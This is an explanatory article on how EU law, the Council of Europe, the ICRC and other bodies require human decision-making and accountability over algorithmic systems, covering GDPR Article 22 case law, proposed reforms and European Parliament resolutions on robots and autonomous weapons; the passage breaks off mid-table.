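# Human agency over algorithmic decisions in the texts of international bodies

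## What the principle says and which bodies state it

Several international bodies hold that a computer system may help a person make a decision but may not take that person's place, and that legal rules bind people, states and organisations rather than machines. This position appears in European data protection law, the EU's AI Act, texts of the European Parliament, the Council of Europe, the OECD, UNESCO and the UN General Assembly, and more than a decade of talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. These texts share a vocabulary of human agency, human oversight and human control, but differ considerably in their provisions and in whether they are binding.

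### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan of 8,000 euros. A credit agency's software scores her using her past payments and the records of people who resemble her. The bank turns down anyone who scores below 40. She scores 37, and a clerk sends her a rejection letter.

When a bank refuses a woman credit because of her score, it can be unclear who made the decision. A clerk signed the refusal, but a manager set the threshold, and a credit agency's software produced the score. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a question of this kind in 2023, in a case about a German credit agency. Who answers for the refusal is a separate question. If the score rests on a mistake, the woman will want reasons, a correction and perhaps money, and the bank and the agency may each send her to the other. Data protection rules place duties on the bank and the agency, but none on the software.

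Official texts often answer these questions in one breath. They make three claims:

- A person should make the decision.
- A person or an organisation must answer for the decision.
- Legal rules address people, states and organisations, and not machines.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation that states have tasked with protecting people in armed conflict. In a single paragraph of its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, it writes that the law of armed conflict requires individuals to judge whether an attack is lawful, that those individuals remain accountable for their judgement, and that "it is not the system itself that must comply with the law".

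Small changes to the loan case show that each claim can fail while the others hold. If the bank removes the clerk, and software scores the woman, refuses her and writes the letter overnight, no person has made the decision. The bank can still owe her reasons and compensation, and the law still addresses the bank. If the clerk instead reads the whole file and refuses the loan on his own judgement, in a country where applicants have no right to reasons and nowhere to complain, a person has decided but nobody answers for the decision. That country's rules still address only people and companies. Finally, a legislature could give the scoring software legal personality, meaning that it holds rights and duties in its own name, and set up an insurance fund to pay for its errors. The law would then address a machine, but the bank could still keep a clerk in charge of every loan and remain liable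 alongside the fund.

People who agree that a human should decide may want this for reasons that lead to different rules. In the debate on military AI, *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) finds wide agreement that people should stay in the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) but little agreement on why. Some want a person in control so that they can always trace a bad outcome back to a human. Others think that only humans can carry out the rules of war, because the drafters had human beings in mind.

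Neither reason shows that every decision needs a person behind it. If the aim is accountability, a law can name in advance who is accountable, as with the bank that runs its refusals overnight. The argument from the drafters' intentions works only if the rule in question requires an act of judgement and not just a result. A speed limit requires only a result, and a device that caps a lorry's speed complies with it without anyone making a judgement. The law of armed conflict also contains the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The two have no common unit, and the commander has to weigh them on the information available at the time.

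The ICRC concludes that a human must judge whether an attack is proportionate, though software may inform that judgement. Some armed forces already use programs that estimate civilian casualties, and the ICRC does not object so long as the estimate is one source among several. Other lawyers reply that a commander can exercise the required judgement beforehand, by fixing where and for how long a weapon may operate, and that the machine then only carries it out. States have not settled this. The same divide between fixed rules and judgement exists in lending, where a ban on using an applicant's sex as an input works like a speed limit, while a duty to consider each applicant's circumstances looks more like proportionality.

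### Agency, oversight and the three positions

Human agency, in these texts, is people's capacity to make their own informed decisions and act on them. In a 2021 piece for the Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, Taylor Woodcock traces the idea to the philosopher Joseph Raz, drawing on a lecture by the law professor Andrew Murray. Raz holds that agency requires a capacity to choose, options to choose between, and freedom from interference or coercion.

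Murray thinks algorithms threaten the agency of both the people who use a system, because it determines what information reaches them, and the people it makes calculations about, because it reduces them to data points. In the loan case, the clerk sees the number 37 but not the months in hospital that explain the missed payments, and the applicant cannot tell which of her circumstances counted. Murray adds that machine-learning systems are often "unknowable" even to specialists. This makes it hard to decide how much to hand over to them, because nobody can say exactly what they would be giving up.

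Human oversight means the practical arrangements by which a person can follow, correct, override or stop a system. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which a group of experts wrote for the Commission in 2019, treat agency and oversight as a single requirement, under which systems should let people make informed decisions and should have proper oversight mechanisms. Agency and oversight can exist separately. For example, a clerk who can override a system but has to process forty files an hour has formal oversight but very little agency. The ICRC describes a military version of this problem, in which someone launches an attack based solely on a program's output and so becomes a "human rubber stamp". It attributes this partly to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it.

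The ability to override a system is also of little help to a person who cannot tell when to override it. For this reason, the ICRC asks that users of an autonomous weapon (one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action) be able to predict its effects with reasonable certainty. It considers that users who cannot understand, predict or explain what the weapon does have lost control of its effects, even if the weapon has an override.

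The guidelines name three positions that a person can take relative to a system, and a bank can have all of them at once:

- **In the loop**, a person approves each decision. The clerk has to confirm every refusal before the letter goes out.
- **On the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. Software blocks suspicious card payments within a second, and an analyst watches the stream and releases the ones it blocked by mistake.
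- **In command**, a person decides whether and how the system is used at all. The bank's board allows software to score small loans but not mortgages, and can withdraw it altogether.

These positions differ in how far they support the claim that a person should make the decision. The clerk in the loop can at least look at the woman's file, but the board never sees it. A text that calls only for people in command therefore lets software decide individual cases, while one that calls for people in the loop does not, at least not openly.

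Actual proposals tend to combine the positions. The ICRC proposes that states limit in advance the kinds of target an autonomous weapon may attack, the area and duration of its operation, and the number of its strikes, which puts a person in command. It also proposes that a user supervise the weapon and switch it off in time if necessary, which puts that user on the loop. But it asks for this only "to the maximum extent feasible", and where supervision is not feasible it would accept a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or disable itself.

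### To whom the law is addressed

An addressee of law is the person or body that a legal rule binds and that can be held to it. This usually means that a court can hear a claim against the addressee and order it to pay, to stop or to go to prison. Scoring software owns nothing and cannot appear in court, so an order against it would have an effect only through whoever runs it.

The law's addressees have never been limited to human beings. Companies and states are addressees, though neither has a mind of its own, and courts in medieval Europe tried animals for crimes. Legal systems decide which entities count, and they could decide differently. The statement that law does not address machines is therefore partly a description of present law and partly a recommendation to keep it that way. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page of questions and answers, says that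 "humans – not machines – remain legally responsible" for decisions on the use of force. This is correct as a description, and the word "remain" also hints at the recommendation.

The rules differ in whom they bind. The European Convention on Human Rights binds states, so a person cannot sue a private bank under it but can complain that their state failed to protect them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation binds the bank directly.

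Murray's case for human agency concerns more than who can be sued, because he sees law itself as a product of collective human agency. In his view, people make rules for themselves, and the rule of law puts that idea into practice. Dimitri van den Meerssche (2020), in *The Time has Come for International Regulation on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Murray, calls human agency and autonomy "the backbone of the modern rule of law". If algorithms increasingly filter what citizens and legislators know of the world, that filtering will shape the laws they make. Murray concludes that new international rules are urgently needed and that an international institution should write them.

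Woodcock is more hesitant in her Asser Institute article. She thinks the argument is missing a step, because nobody has worked out how far existing law already presupposes human agency. If a commander's duties under the law of armed conflict presume a free and informed decision, a commander who relies too heavily on software may already be in breach, and the existing rules may go further than Murray thinks. This seems a fair objection, and it also explains why so much official drafting restates what current law is supposed to require.

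### The bodies and the force of their texts

The **European Parliament** and the **European Commission** are institutions of the European Union, which has 27 member states. The Commission proposes laws. The Parliament, whose members are elected by citizens, adopts most of them together with the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit. A law in the form of a regulation binds states, companies and individuals throughout the Union without further national legislation. The Parliament also passes resolutions by itself. These bind nobody outside the Parliament, but if one formally requests a law, the Commission must either propose it or give reasons for declining. Commission guidelines are also advisory. The European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the experts' ethics guidelines "non-binding".

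The **Council of Europe**, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, is not an EU institution. TermCoord's *European Election Countdown* (2019), a note from the European Parliament's terminology unit, points out that it is easily confused with two bodies that are, the Council of the EU and the European Council, where heads of state and government meet. By its own account, the Council of Europe has 46 member states, including every member of the EU. Its Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments, addresses recommendations to the member states. Its Parliamentary Assembly consists of 306 members of national parliaments and passes resolutions and recommendations. These texts are not binding, but the organisation's treaties bind the states that ratify them. The treaties include the European Convention on Human Rights and a 2024 convention on AI. ASEF's *Human Rights and Artificial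 Intelligence* (2025), a concept note from the Asia-Europe Foundation, names the AI convention and the EU's AI Act as the binding instruments at European level.

The **expert group on lethal autonomous weapons** works under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. The group consists of government delegations and decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Its reports and principles create no legal duties. To create them, the treaty's parties would have to adopt a new protocol, as they did in 1995 to ban blinding lasers, and it would bind only the states that accepted it. CESCUBE's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Governance Deficit*, a think-tank paper, criticizes a decade of expert deliberation without a binding result. The talks began with informal meetings in 2014, and the group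 in its present form first met in 2017.

The **OECD**'s members are mostly wealthy market economies. Its governing council can adopt decisions, which bind the members, or recommendations, which do not. It chose a recommendation for AI. **UNESCO**, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has a similar choice between conventions and recommendations. Its recommendations are also non-binding, but each member state must submit them to its competent authorities and report on what it has done.

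Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the **UN General Assembly**. Its resolutions are recommendations, except those on internal matters such as the UN's budget, but they can still lead to further work. In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, and the ICRC wrote its submission in response.

A text without legal force may also gain it later. *New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* calls this "norm diffusion", in which a standard develops outside formal lawmaking, national legislatures copy it into binding statutes, and international law follows late or not at all. Something similar happened inside the EU. In its 2020 White Paper, the European Commission noted that existing legislation in many sectors did not specifically cover human oversight, one of the requirements in the experts' non-binding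 guidelines. Four years later, the AI Act made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

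## The right not to be judged by a machine alone

The rule that a person may not be judged by a machine alone predates most of the technology it now governs. France enacted it on 6 January 1978, in a data protection law that followed a public outcry over a government plan to link its files on citizens through a single identity number.

Article 2 of that law barred judges from using an automated profile of a person as a basis for any ruling that involved an assessment of that person's behaviour. Public authorities and private companies could use a profile in such decisions, but not as their only basis. A French bank in 1980 could therefore score a loan applicant, but it needed something besides the score to refuse her. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

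The European Union adopted the rule for companies and authorities in Article 15 of its 1995 data protection directive, but left out the stricter one for courts. The Commission had explained in a 1992 draft that the purpose was to stop decision-makers from handing responsibility to a machine whose output looks objective. Article 15 covered decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of a person, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Under its exception for contracts, a bank could grant a loan automatically without further safeguards, since the applicant got what she had asked for, but a bank that refused one automatically had to offer a safeguard, such as a chance to put her point of view.

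A directive binds states, which then write their own laws, and those laws differed on this point. German law forbade decisions made by a machine alone unless an exception applied. Under the British Data Protection Act of 1998, a person had to send the company a written notice in advance, or ask it to reconsider within 21 days of learning about the decision.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, replaced these national versions with a single text. A company that breaches Article 22 risks a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

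### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision" that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice explained that the article applies only if there is a decision, the decision is solely automated, and it has such effects.

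The GDPR defines none of these terms. Most of the detail comes from guidelines that the EU's national data protection authorities adopted jointly in 2017 and revised in 2018. They are not binding, but the Court cites them. Their examples of legal effects include the cancellation of a contract, the denial of housing benefit and a refusal of entry at a border. A decision affects someone "similarly significantly" if it greatly affects their circumstances or choices, has a long-lasting effect, or excludes them from something. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Targeted advertising usually does not have such an effect, though the authorities make an exception for cases such as repeated advertisements for high-interest loans to people already in financial trouble.

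The word "solely" matters most, because a company could try to escape the article by adding a person who does nothing. Under the authorities' guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result. Human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data, so a clerk who sends a rejection letter to everyone who scores below 40 does not qualify.

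The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023, in a case that drivers brought against Uber after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that this review was much more than symbolic, and it treated the deactivations as automated decisions. Uber therefore bore the burden of showing real human involvement, which seems right, since drivers cannot see how the company reviews their cases.

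Article 22 has three exceptions. A company or authority may take a solely automated decision in any of these situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

The authorities read "necessary" narrowly. A company that could reach the same goal by less intrusive means does not need full automation. Full automation may be necessary, for example, when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot sift them by hand.

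National legislators also face limits when they use the second exception. In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council accepted that officials could take certain individual decisions by algorithm alone, but not with algorithms that revise their own rules without the authority's control. The authority must be able to explain to each person in detail how the system treated their case. Article 22 is stricter about solely automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, and permits them only with explicit consent or on the basis of a law that serves a substantial public interest, with safeguards in both cases.

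A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least offer human intervention, let the person express their point of view, and provide a way to contest the decision. Where it relies on a law, that law must contain the safeguards, and the CJEU held that they must include the same three safeguards. The reviewer needs the power to change the decision and should consider any new information the applicant supplies.

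Under the exceptions, people are entitled to human intervention only after the automated decision and only if they ask for it, which many will not do. A woman whom an online lender lawfully refuses within seconds, for example, has no right to have a human make the initial decision.

### A prohibition or a right to invoke

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 forbids solely automated decisions or only lets people refuse them. If people must invoke the right, a bank can let software reject applicants until one of them objects. If the article is a prohibition, the bank must qualify for an exception before it uses the software, and a regulator can act without waiting for a complaint.

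Those who saw a right to invoke could point out that the article speaks of a "right" and stands in the chapter on individual rights, directly after the right to object. They could also cite the directive on police data that the EU adopted on the same day, which requires states to provide for automated decisions "to be prohibited" unless a law authorises them. That wording suggests that the legislators would have written an explicit ban into the article if they had wanted one.

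The reply was that the rest of Article 22 makes little sense on this reading. An exception for people who have explicitly consented is pointless if a machine alone can already judge anyone who has not objected. The safeguards would also apply oddly. Someone who consented could demand a human review, but someone who merely failed to object could not, because the article attaches that right only to the exceptions.

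The data protection authorities read the article as a prohibition, and the CJEU agreed. It called Article 22(1) a "prohibition in principle", which a company can breach even if nobody invokes it. The judges dealt with this point in only a few lines, relying on the opinion of their Advocate General, an independent adviser to the Court. But their ruling settles the matter for national courts, at least while the article keeps its present wording.

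### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies banks and other businesses with information on people's creditworthiness. Its score is the predicted probability that a person will pay her debts, based on the behaviour of people with similar characteristics.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

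OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. Under the GDPR, a person facing a solely automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court noticed that if only the bank had made the decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information, and the bank could not supply it because SCHUFA had never given the bank the details. The court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be the decision.

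On 7 December 2023 the CJEU answered that it could. It reasoned in three steps:

- The concept of a decision is broad. It covers any act that may affect a person in a significant way, and so it can include the result of a calculation.
- Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
- The effect on OQ was significant, because the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

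Where the lender "draws strongly" on the score, producing the score is itself a solely automated decision. The Court added that any narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

Before this judgment, a bank that had an employee sign each refusal could argue that a person had decided. Now there may already be a solely automated decision before the file reaches the employee, and SCHUFA is responsible for it. The Court treated the algorithm only as SCHUFA's means of deciding.

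The Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score itself to count as a decision. Refusing low scorers in "almost all cases" is clearly enough, but a bank that approves a third of them after a proper look at their files might fall outside the ruling. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* observes that the effect of a score depends mainly on how lenders behave. The same score could then be a decision at one bank and only one input to a decision at another, and SCHUFA may not know which. It is also unclear how far the ruling helps when a bank calculates its own scores. The judges were worried about the gap that arises when one company has the information and another sends the refusal. A bank with in-house software does both, so an applicant there may have to rely on the rule against token human involvement.

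The ruling also did not decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. If the score is a decision, SCHUFA needs an exception to the prohibition, and the Wiesbaden court saw only one candidate, a section of the German data protection act on scoring. That section regulates how businesses may use a score but not how an agency produces one, so the court seriously doubted that it was sufficient. The CJEU left this question to the Wiesbaden court but warned that without a valid legal basis SCHUFA would automatically breach the prohibition.

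### What the company has to explain

If a score counts as a decision, the person scored can ask for the logic behind it. The CJEU considered how much she can ask for in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused CK a contract that would have cost ten euros a month because an automated credit check had found her unable to pay. Dun & Bradstreet, the company behind the check, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, showed very good credit standing, the opposite of what had led to the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. The company provided nothing further, but the city authorities in Vienna, who had to enforce the ruling, declared themselves satisfied, and CK sued again.

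The court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what a sufficient explanation would contain. The expert asked for CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also asked for a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

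The CJEU instead held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how an automated decision came about and why it had the result it did. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi had argued in 2017 that the regulation contains no right to an explanation of individual decisions, since only its non-binding preamble mentions one. The Court derived the right from the purpose of the binding rules, reasoning that people cannot contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it.

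The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither merely handing over a complex formula nor describing every step in detail satisfies the duty. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court suggested that in a case like CK's it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might tell the applicant with 37 points that she would have scored 44 without two missed payments in March.

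A sentence like this is much more useful to her than a formula, because she can reply that she was in hospital in March. It helps her less if she suspects that the rule itself is unfair, for example because the software marks down everyone in her postcode. Someone has to examine the whole model to find that out.

A second part of the ruling at least partly provides for this. A company that withholds information by invoking trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Under the ruling, an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a business secret was at stake was incompatible with the GDPR.

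The GDPR guarantees information about the logic behind a decision only when the decision is solely automated. If a person really makes the decision, the company may owe less of an explanation, even if an algorithm's score weighed heavily. The AI Act later added a separate right to an explanation that also covers decisions people make on the basis of certain high-risk systems.

### Convention 108+

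The Council of Europe has a data protection treaty, Convention 108 of 1981, that is also open to states outside Europe. The original text contains no rule on automated decisions. In 2018 the Council opened an amending protocol for signature, and the amended treaty is known as Convention 108+. Its Article 9 resembles Article 22 of the GDPR but differs in several phrases.

| Element | GDPR | Convention 108+, Article 9 |
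|---|---|---|
| Type of rule | "right not to be subject to a decision" | A right, in nearly the same words |
| Automation | "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" | "based solely on an automated processing of data" |
| Effect | Legal effects, or effects that are similarly significant | "significantly affecting him or her" |
| Condition | None | "without having his or her views taken into consideration" |
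| Exceptions | Contract, law or explicit consent | A law with suitable safeguards |
| Reasons | Information about the logic, at least for solely automated decisions | "knowledge of the reasoning" behind any processing whose results apply to the person |

Under the condition in the fourth row, the convention allows a solely automated decision if the person's views have been taken into account. According to the treaty's explanatory report, people should have a meaningful opportunity to argue, for instance, that their data are wrong or that the profile does not fit their situation. But Article 9 guarantees a hearing without mentioning human intervention, so a state could perhaps argue that software provides the hearing when it processes an applicant's objections. This reading would be strained, but the text does not clearly exclude it.

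With that condition, the convention has less need of exceptions for contracts and consent. It also goes further than the GDPR on reasons, because its right to know the reasoning does not depend on full automation. An applicant could invoke it even if a diligent clerk had made the final decision. The explanatory report gives the example of credit scoring, and says that people should learn the logic that led to a "yes" or "no" as well as the answer itself.

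The convention is legally weaker, since it binds companies only through national law. The protocol enters into force once all parties to the old convention have ratified it or, since October 2023, once 38 of them have. In 2025 the number of ratifications was in the low thirties, so Article 9 was not in force. Article 9 would change little for EU residents, because the GDPR already protects them. It would matter more in parties outside the EU, such as Argentina and Uruguay.

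### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several EU data laws. Article 22 would no longer begin with a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. It would instead allow decisions with legal or similarly significant effects to rest solely on automated processing only in the three situations that are now exceptions to that right. The contract exception would apply even if a human could have made the decision.

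This addition is the most important part of the change. Under the authorities' narrow reading, a lender has to show that it needs software to decide, whereas under the Commission's it would only have to show that it needs to make a decision, which is true of every loan.

The Commission argues that its draft would improve legal certainty. Companies find it hard to tell when automation counts as necessary, and a lender with thousands of small applications may gain little from having a clerk check each one. The draft would keep the safeguards, so a refused applicant could still demand human intervention. The phrase "may only" also arguably expresses a prohibition more clearly than the present wording.

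*The Digital Omnibus*, by the civil society network European Digital Rights (EDRi), describes Article 22 as one of the GDPR's key safeguards and the proposal as an attempt to weaken it. The two EU-level regulators, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, responded in February 2026 with their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion on Digital Omnibus*. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, they want Article 22 to keep the prohibition in principle that the Court found in it. But they support clarifying the exceptions, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, and in their press release the EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked for changes that are "meaningful and legally sound".

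The objection to the wording looks weaker to an outsider than the objection to the contract clause, because courts could read a prohibition into either version. But if a lender can automate every refusal because every loan requires a decision, the prohibition will rarely apply in consumer credit, and applicants will be protected almost entirely by the right to ask for a person to intervene afterwards.

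The member states' governments seem to have had doubts too. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU appeared to have removed the changes to Article 22. The governments needed several more months to agree on the rest. They failed to reach a planned agreement in June after Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to the Czech industry association AAVIT in *Digital Omnibus*, and a further attempt failed on 7 October. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the member states' ambassadors approved a 179-page negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026.

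Summaries of this mandate do not mention Article 22. For example, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, from the Society for Computers & Law, covers the main GDPR amendments, from personal data to breach notifications, but lists no change to automated decisions. This fits EDRi's finding, but summaries can leave things out, so the omission is weak evidence that the governments want the article to stay exactly as it is.

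The European Parliament has yet to adopt a position, and negotiations with the Council cannot begin until it does. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Rijo found no date for a vote. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports an assessment by the privacy organisation noyb that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, while the centre-left has pushed to keep the current ones and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. Until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text, Article 22 continues to apply as the Court interpreted it in SCHUFA.

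## The European Parliament's resolutions

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people against certain automated decisions about them. Since 2017, the European Parliament has applied the same idea to robots, weapons, courts and workplaces in non-binding resolutions.

The Parliament formally asked the Commission to propose a law in four of its seven main resolutions on the subject, those on robotics (2017), ethics (2020), civil liability (2020) and algorithmic management (2025). In the other three, on autonomous weapons (2018), military and public uses of AI (2021) and criminal justice uses of AI (2021), it gave its opinion and urged others to act.

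### Electronic persons

To get compensation, an injured person usually has to find someone who caused the harm and could have avoided it. Members of the Parliament doubted that this would work for robots that learn from experience. Suppose a delivery robot learns on its rounds to take corners tightly and knocks down a cyclist. If the robot left the factory without a defect and the owner followed the manual, the cyclist may get nothing.

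The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017, asked the Commission to study six ways of closing this gap. Five involved compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for those who pay into a fund, and a public register. The sixth was to create, "in the long run", a special legal status that would make at least the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

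With such a status, the cyclist could sue the robot. She could use its registration number to find its fund, the names of the contributors and the limits on its liability for property damage. A court would order the robot to pay from the fund, so the robot itself would have a legal duty and a debt. If the legislators also chose limited liability, the manufacturer and the owner might owe little beyond their contributions.

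The rest of the resolution mostly keeps to the traditional view. The Parliament noted that, at least for the time being, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". It treated the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which tell robots not to harm people, as rules for designers, producers and operators, because nobody can convert them into machine code. In the annex on what the requested law should contain, members recommended insurance and a fund but did not mention electronic persons.

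The Parliament also called it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times". For surgical robots, it wanted a human surgeon to plan the treatment and make the final decision to carry it out. On self-driving cars, members noted how much depends on the driver's reaction time when the car unexpectedly hands back control. The same applies to human oversight generally, since a person who has to take over needs time to understand what is happening.

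The online summary of the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* gives the vote as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The Parliament's press release from the day of the vote gives it as 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions.

### The case against robot personality

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics from 14 countries published an open letter to the Commission against electronic personality. They thought that the Parliament had overestimated even the most advanced robots, partly under the influence of science fiction, and that it was wrong to assume nobody could prove liability. They also went through the legal models that a robot's status could follow:

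- If robots had the status of natural persons, they would hold human rights, such as a right to dignity or to pay, in conflict with the rights of actual people.
- A company is a legal person, but there are always people behind it who represent and direct it. The experts saw nobody in this role for an autonomous robot.
- A trust also needs a human being as trustee, so it would not remove the need to find a responsible person.

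Before the vote, the French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans advised the European Parliament's legal affairs committee against legal personality for robots in the 2016 study *European civil law rules in robotics*. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and other groups in EU lawmaking, objected in 2017 that robot personality would create a moral hazard, because manufacturers would have less reason to build safe robots if the robots themselves were liable.

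Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg socialist who had drafted the resolution, replied that she had in mind a status like a company's, not a human being's. The comparison is weak on money, because a company earns its own, while a robot would have only what its manufacturer or owner paid into a compensation fund. Compulsory insurance could collect the same sums from the same people without creating a new kind of legal person. Legal personality would still spare an injured person from working out which of several companies to sue, but the legislator can achieve that by making one of them liable regardless of fault.

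In its resolution on civil liability of 20 October 2020, passed by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions, the European Parliament declared that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". It saw no need to give them legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Under the draft regulation attached to the resolution, operators of high-risk systems would be liable even without fault, up to 2 million euros for death or injury and 1 million for other damage, and would have to carry insurance.

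This reversal took less than four years. The Commission never proposed electronic personality, and in 2019 a group of liability experts it had appointed also found it unnecessary. But the Commission did not adopt the Parliament's alternative either. In 2022 it proposed an AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove but would not have made operators liable regardless of fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. A revised product liability directive of 2024 covers software and makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, but generally not customers who only operate the systems.

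On the same day in October 2020, the Parliament requested a regulation on the ethics of AI, by 559 votes to 44 with 88 abstentions. Its draft demanded full human oversight of high-risk technologies "at any time" and a way for people to regain full control when needed. This demand was more successful, because the Commission proposed the AI Act six months later. The Act requires weaker oversight, since the requirement varies with the system's risk and context of use. The resolution's influence is also hard to judge, because the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised AI legislation in 2019, before she took office.

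### Autonomous weapons

On 12 September 2018 the Parliament adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. It described these as weapons without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets. Members argued that machines cannot make the human-like decisions required by the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution in attack, and that people must remain accountable for life-and-death decisions.

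The Parliament asked the member states and the EU's foreign policy chief for a common European position in time for a meeting of the CCW's parties that November. It also asked them to work towards negotiations on "a legally binding instrument prohibiting" such weapons, as quoted in *European Parliament’s New Guidelines on Military and Non-Military use of AI*. In January 2021 it was still asking for both. EU governments decide on foreign and defence policy among themselves, usually by unanimity, and the Parliament has no vote.

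Parliament does have a vote on EU spending programmes, and it had some success there. The 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development, excludes lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over strikes against humans. The fund may still pay for defences against such weapons. The rule is binding but much narrower than a ban, because any government can still develop the same weapons with its own money.

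### One principle for armies, offices and courts

On 20 January 2021 the Parliament adopted a single resolution on how international law applies to AI in civil and military uses and in the exercise of state authority outside criminal justice. Gilles Lebreton, a French member of the far-right Identity and Democracy group, drafted it. It passed by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions, the closest of the seven votes.

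The resolution rests on the principle that AI should never be more than an aid to people who are deciding or acting. Lebreton stated it in those terms, as quoted in The Defense Post's *EU Adopts Ethical Guidelines for Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Wahl (2021), in *EP Input on AI*, members emphasised that this holds in any area, especially those the state manages, such as justice.

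The European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial intelligence*, lists two further requirements that apply to soldiers and civil servants alike. People must always be able to "correct, halt or disable" a system that behaves unexpectedly or has been hacked. They must also keep ultimate responsibility for decisions, so that the human who made them can be identified. Members thus treated human decision-making and human accountability as a single demand.

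A benefits official who signs refusals without time to check them is easy to identify and may take the blame for the software's mistakes. Being able to halt the system does little to help him, because that is useful when a system visibly goes wrong, and a wrongly refused benefit looks like any other refusal.

For weapons, the Parliament asked for more than the human power to halt a system. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*, its position is that a human must always make the decision to select a target and take lethal action. This wording seems to require a human in the loop for every strike, not just on the loop.

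The passages on weapons are also hard to reconcile. Members called for a ban on "killer robots", but in the same resolution accepted lethal autonomous weapons as a last resort, lawful only under strict human control. These positions would be compatible if the ban covered only weapons without such control, but under the Parliament's 2018 definition all lethal autonomous weapons lack meaningful human control, so none would qualify for use as a last resort.

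In the parts on public authority, members wanted governments to assess the risks before automating any exercise of state power. They insisted that AI cannot replace a human being in passing judgment or making any final decision in court. Judges who use evidence from AI should have to give reasons for their decisions. The fate of the main demands varied:

| Demand in January 2021 | What became of it |
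|---|---|
| People can correct, halt or disable AI in civil and military use | Law for high-risk civil systems under the AI Act, which exempts military ones |
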